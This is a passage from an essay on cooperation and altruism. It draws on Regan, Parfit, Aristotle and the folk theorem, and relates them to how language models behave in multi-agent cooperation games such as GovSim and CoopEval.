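If both push, neither could have improved the result by acting differently. But the same is true if neither pushes, because either of them would have reduced the total from 6 to 0 by pushing alone. Both have then done what act-utilitarianism requires, yet the total is 6 when it could have been 10. Regan calls the theory indeterminate because, even if we know that everyone has obeyed it, we can't tell what they did or how well things turned out.

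More goodwill would not help, since each agent could already care only about the total. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. An agent that has to guess should push its button only if it thinks the other is more than 37.5 per cent likely to push. If two perfect altruists each put that chance at one in three, neither will push, which will confirm the pessimism of both.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that if agents like these are both rational and well-meaning, and each knows this about the other, they will choose the combination with the highest total. Regan agrees that in some sense they obviously should push, but he denies that act-utilitarianism makes it obvious. Under that theory, Whiff should respond to what Poof actually does, however foolish that is.

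Another defence relies on symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so whatever the theory requires of one it must require of the other, and the best thing for both to do is push. Regan replies by changing the numbers. Suppose the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. The symmetry argument still has both push, which is now worse than if only one did. The collective-risk game that Willis and colleagues used has a similar structure, with four altruists contributing where two would be enough. Identical copies of one model tend to reason alike, so Regan's original game should be easy for them and this version hard.

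Regan's remedy, co-operative utilitarianism, is a procedure for each agent to follow:

1. Be ready to do your part in a joint plan with anyone else who is willing.
2. Identify the others who are willing, who understand the situation, and who have correctly identified their fellow co-operators.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving, or would respond to you.
4. Work out the best plan for the co-operators, given what the rest will do.
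5. Do your part in it.

If Whiff and Poof both follow the procedure correctly, both push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff leaves him out of the group and doesn't push either. An agent that finds no willing partner does the best it can alone. Regan argues that however many agents follow the procedure correctly, they get the best result possible given everyone else's behaviour. He also argues that no theory can guarantee this if it only specifies which act to perform.

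Identifying the other co-operators is by far the hardest step. Whether Whiff should count on Poof depends on whether Poof counts on Whiff, and so on without end. Regan thinks the agents can stop after a few correct beliefs, as long as nobody holds a false one further along the chain. But a single false belief can make the plan fail. If Poof wants the best total and wrongly thinks that only Whiff needs to push, he will not push his button, and a well-informed Whiff must not push either. The fishermen in GovSim could not identify the other co-operators before their first harvest.

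Derek Parfit, who read Regan's manuscript for the publisher, proposed a simpler addition to the theory in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). He says that someone who has done the best act open to them individually should still ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better together. If they could have persuaded the group to do better, they ought to have done so. This rule helps only agents who have the chance to persuade each other, and Parfit concedes that it doesn't settle every coordination problem.

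### What one more helper adds

Well-meaning agents can also go wrong by misjudging how much their contribution matters. In one of Parfit's examples, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If the fifth person joins and the credit is divided equally, each of the five has saved 20 lives, which looks better than saving ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the ten other people die unnecessarily.

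Parfit would have the rescuer ask how many more people will live if they join. This question also gives the right answer when there are only four rescuers and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. That rescuer's equal share of the credit for the miners is only 25 lives, but all hundred miners die if the rescuer leaves. In Huynh and colleagues' climate game, some models kept paying into a fund that had already reached its target. Whatever their reasons, their extra payments were as unnecessary as a fifth rescuer on the platform.

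An altruist who wants the miners to be saved, rather than to be the one who saves them, should find it easier to walk away. *Doing Our "Best"?* (Hayward 2023), a paper on utilitarianism and the "Altruist's Dilemma", begins from this kind of concern, on which what matters is that the world becomes a better place, and it would be "terribly self-important" to care whether one makes it better oneself.

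It is just as easy to underestimate a contribution. Parfit imagines a thousand wounded, thirsty men in a desert and a thousand altruists with a pint of water each. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart that will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. An altruist who believes that a benefit nobody can notice is no benefit will keep the pint, and if they all reason this way, the men get nothing. Parfit concludes that each should pour, given that enough others will, because together they relieve a great deal of pain. A kind fisherman in a fleet of thousands could make the same mistake and conclude that the fish he leaves in the water benefit nobody.

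### When everyone looks after their own

Whiff and Poof share a single goal. Most decent people also have goals of their own, such as their children's welfare, and Parfit shows that this makes the problem worse. Suppose two strangers who can't communicate each have four children whose lives are in danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's family does better if that parent saves their own child. If both do so, two of the eight children survive, whereas six would have survived if both had saved the other's children.

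Players don't have to be selfish to face a prisoner's dilemma. Parfit's examples include two lawyers who each put their own client first, and poor fishermen who overfish to feed their families. Whatever the others do, each fisherman's children eat slightly better if he doesn't limit his catch, but all the children eat much worse if nobody limits it than if everybody does. The dilemma arises because each person puts certain people first, whether themselves, their clients or their children.

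Better information about each other would solve Whiff and Poof's problem but not the parents', because each parent would have the same reason to save their own child even if they knew exactly what the other was going to do. In the terms used for the fishing fleets, this is closer to a value failure than to a coordination failure, although most people would hesitate to call a parent's love a defect in values.

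Parfit proposes to change the parents' moral code only where it defeats itself. Ideally, everyone in such a case would do what is better for all the children. If some people won't, a parent should still contribute as long as enough others do. Parfit defines "enough" as the smallest number of contributors whose own children end up better off than if nobody had contributed.

For example, suppose four parents each have one unit to spend on their own child or put into a pot, which doubles and benefits all four children equally:

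| Parents who contribute | Each contributor's child gets | Each other child gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | |

The threshold here is three, so a parent who expects two others to contribute should also contribute, even though keeping the unit would raise their own child's share from 1.5 to 2. An impartial parent would contribute whatever the others do, because the pot doubles every contribution. The altruistic programs that Claude and GPT wrote for Willis and colleagues' game, which has the same payoffs, were closer to Parfit's partial parent.

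Parfit argues that a moral code fails if everyone who follows it does worse by its own standards, as when conscientious parents end up with fewer living children. Someone might reply that morality doesn't promise good results. Parfit answers that a parent's aims would be pointless rules if it didn't matter whether anyone achieved them, and that a moral code has to cover how we should all act. A theory of self-interest can avoid this objection because it is only meant to advise individuals. He makes an exception for love. Parents who could easily abandon their own child to save three strangers' children might not love their children enough, and it may be better to accept the occasional bad outcome. He sees much less excuse for governments that put their own citizens first when this leaves the citizens of every country worse off.

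Someone who gives no weight to their own interests can end up in a similar trap. Parfit mentions this possibility only briefly, but an example is easy to construct. Two people each have a meal worth 3 units to its owner and 2 to the other person. If each cares only about the other, both give their meals away and end up with 2 units instead of 3. The altruism Parfit recommends therefore counts oneself equally with everyone else, which a villager who starves while protecting the lake for others fails to do.

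Parfit describes four motives that can solve dilemmas among large numbers of people. One is equal concern for everyone, and another is Kant's, to act only as one could rationally want everyone to act. The other two depend on what people can expect of each other. Trustworthy people can promise to cooperate if everyone else makes the same promise, but only if they can all communicate. People who dislike free-riding will do their share once they are confident that many others will, but the dislike can't create this confidence.

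### Whether meaning well is enough to be good

Aristotle would have said that an agent that means well but starves its village lacks part of virtue, and has not merely made a mistake. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes natural virtue, such as a kindly or brave temperament, from full virtue, which also requires practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation. He compares a good temperament without judgment to a powerful body without sight, which falls heavily when it moves. Practical wisdom in turn requires good goals, so someone who is skilled at reaching bad ones is merely clever.

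Aristotle pardons people who act wrongly because they didn't know a particular fact, but not those whose ignorance came from carelessness. Nobody told the villagers in Gupta and colleagues' simulation how fast the fish multiplied, so he would probably have excused a bad first guess. He would have been less forgiving of a villager who saw its payoff shrink round after round and didn't fish more.

Aristotle also compares people who know better and still act badly to drunks who recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without understanding them. He had people overcome by appetite in mind, and there is no sign that appetite caused Llama-3-70B's behavior. But the model could calculate a sustainable number of flocks when asked, while its own flocks ate the pasture bare, and Aristotle wouldn't have counted that ability as practical wisdom.

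On the opposing view, an agent can have good motives without being competent, and the reverse. Kant thought that a good will keeps its full worth even when its every effort achieves nothing. Ordinary judgments often separate motive from competence too. A kind doctor who prescribes the wrong dose needs training, but a skilled doctor who poisons patients needs to be stopped, and training would only make things worse. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system can misunderstand its operator or make mistakes and still be aligned.

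By analogy with Christiano's definition, the altruistic villagers were aligned with their neighbours but incompetent, and the remedy would be better information or better reasoning. On a view like Aristotle's, one shouldn't call a model aligned until it also acts well, and a model that manages one lake might not deserve the label at another where the fish multiply faster. Aristotle's standard is safer for deciding whether to put a model in charge of a real fishery, because bad motives and incompetence can both destroy the stock. The distinction between motive and competence is more useful for repairing the model, since better reasoning helps only if the model has the right goals. Whiff and Poof don't fit easily under either view. They may have perfect motives and judge their own options perfectly, and still fail because neither can find out what the other is thinking.

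### What patient selfish players can sustain

Success is also weak evidence of good values. Regan describes two agents who care only about themselves and who each wrongly believe that pushing the button is in their own interest. Both push, and the total is the best possible, the same result that two well-informed and perfectly moral agents would produce.

Selfish players don't need luck to cooperate, though. According to the folk theorem in game theory, when the same players meet repeatedly, with no known end, and care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be stable if each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. A pattern is stable if no player gains by departing from it alone.

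In the three-player public goods game from *CoopEval*, players who care only about their own payoffs can sustain cooperation. Each player earns 1.5 units a round if all contribute, 2 if the player free-rides on the other two, and 1 if nobody contributes. Suppose everyone plans to contribute until someone free-rides and then never to contribute again. A free-rider gains half a unit once and loses half a unit in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above one half, the free-rider can expect more than one later round and so loses on balance. At the 80 per cent chance that Tewolde and colleagues used, the expected loss is 2 units, four times the gain.

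The argument depends on several conditions:

- The players don't know which round will be the last. If they did, they would have nothing to lose by free-riding in it. Cooperation in the round before would then protect nothing either, and so on back to the start.
- They give enough weight to later rounds, and those rounds are likely enough to happen.
- They can find out, at least roughly, what the others did.
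- The others will respond to cheating, and their response costs the cheat more than the cheating gained.

GovSim comes close to meeting these conditions, since it publishes every catch and announces no final month. Each month's stock depends on the last, so the lake isn't strictly a repeated game. But that dependence gives a patient, selfish fisherman a reason to hold back even without any threat, provided the others do so too. A lake that is still full after a year therefore doesn't show whether the five fishermen are altruists or far-sighted egoists.

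The folk theorem also doesn't determine which stable pattern the players will settle on. Permanent free-riding by everyone is stable too, and so are some unfair arrangements. If two of the three players contribute every round and the third contributes every other round, the first two average 1.25 units per round and the third averages 1.75. All three do better than the 1 unit they would earn if cooperation collapsed, so sufficiently patient players could sustain this arrangement indefinitely. If an experiment measured only how long cooperation lasts, this group would get the highest possible score.

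Parfit argues that enlightened self-interest is not enough to sustain cooperation in large groups. Two people who deal with each other repeatedly can each influence what the other does later, so in his view they are seldom in a true prisoner's dilemma. Among thousands of people, what one person does is very unlikely to change what most of the others do, so this reason to cooperate disappears. Each person then gains by taking more, even in the long run. Taxes or penalties can solve the problem, and Parfit notes that it is often easier to change people's situation than to change people. But passing such a law usually takes work from many people, and everyone benefits whether or not they helped. He therefore thinks that a large group may never get its law unless some members are willing to do their share when it isn't in their own interest.
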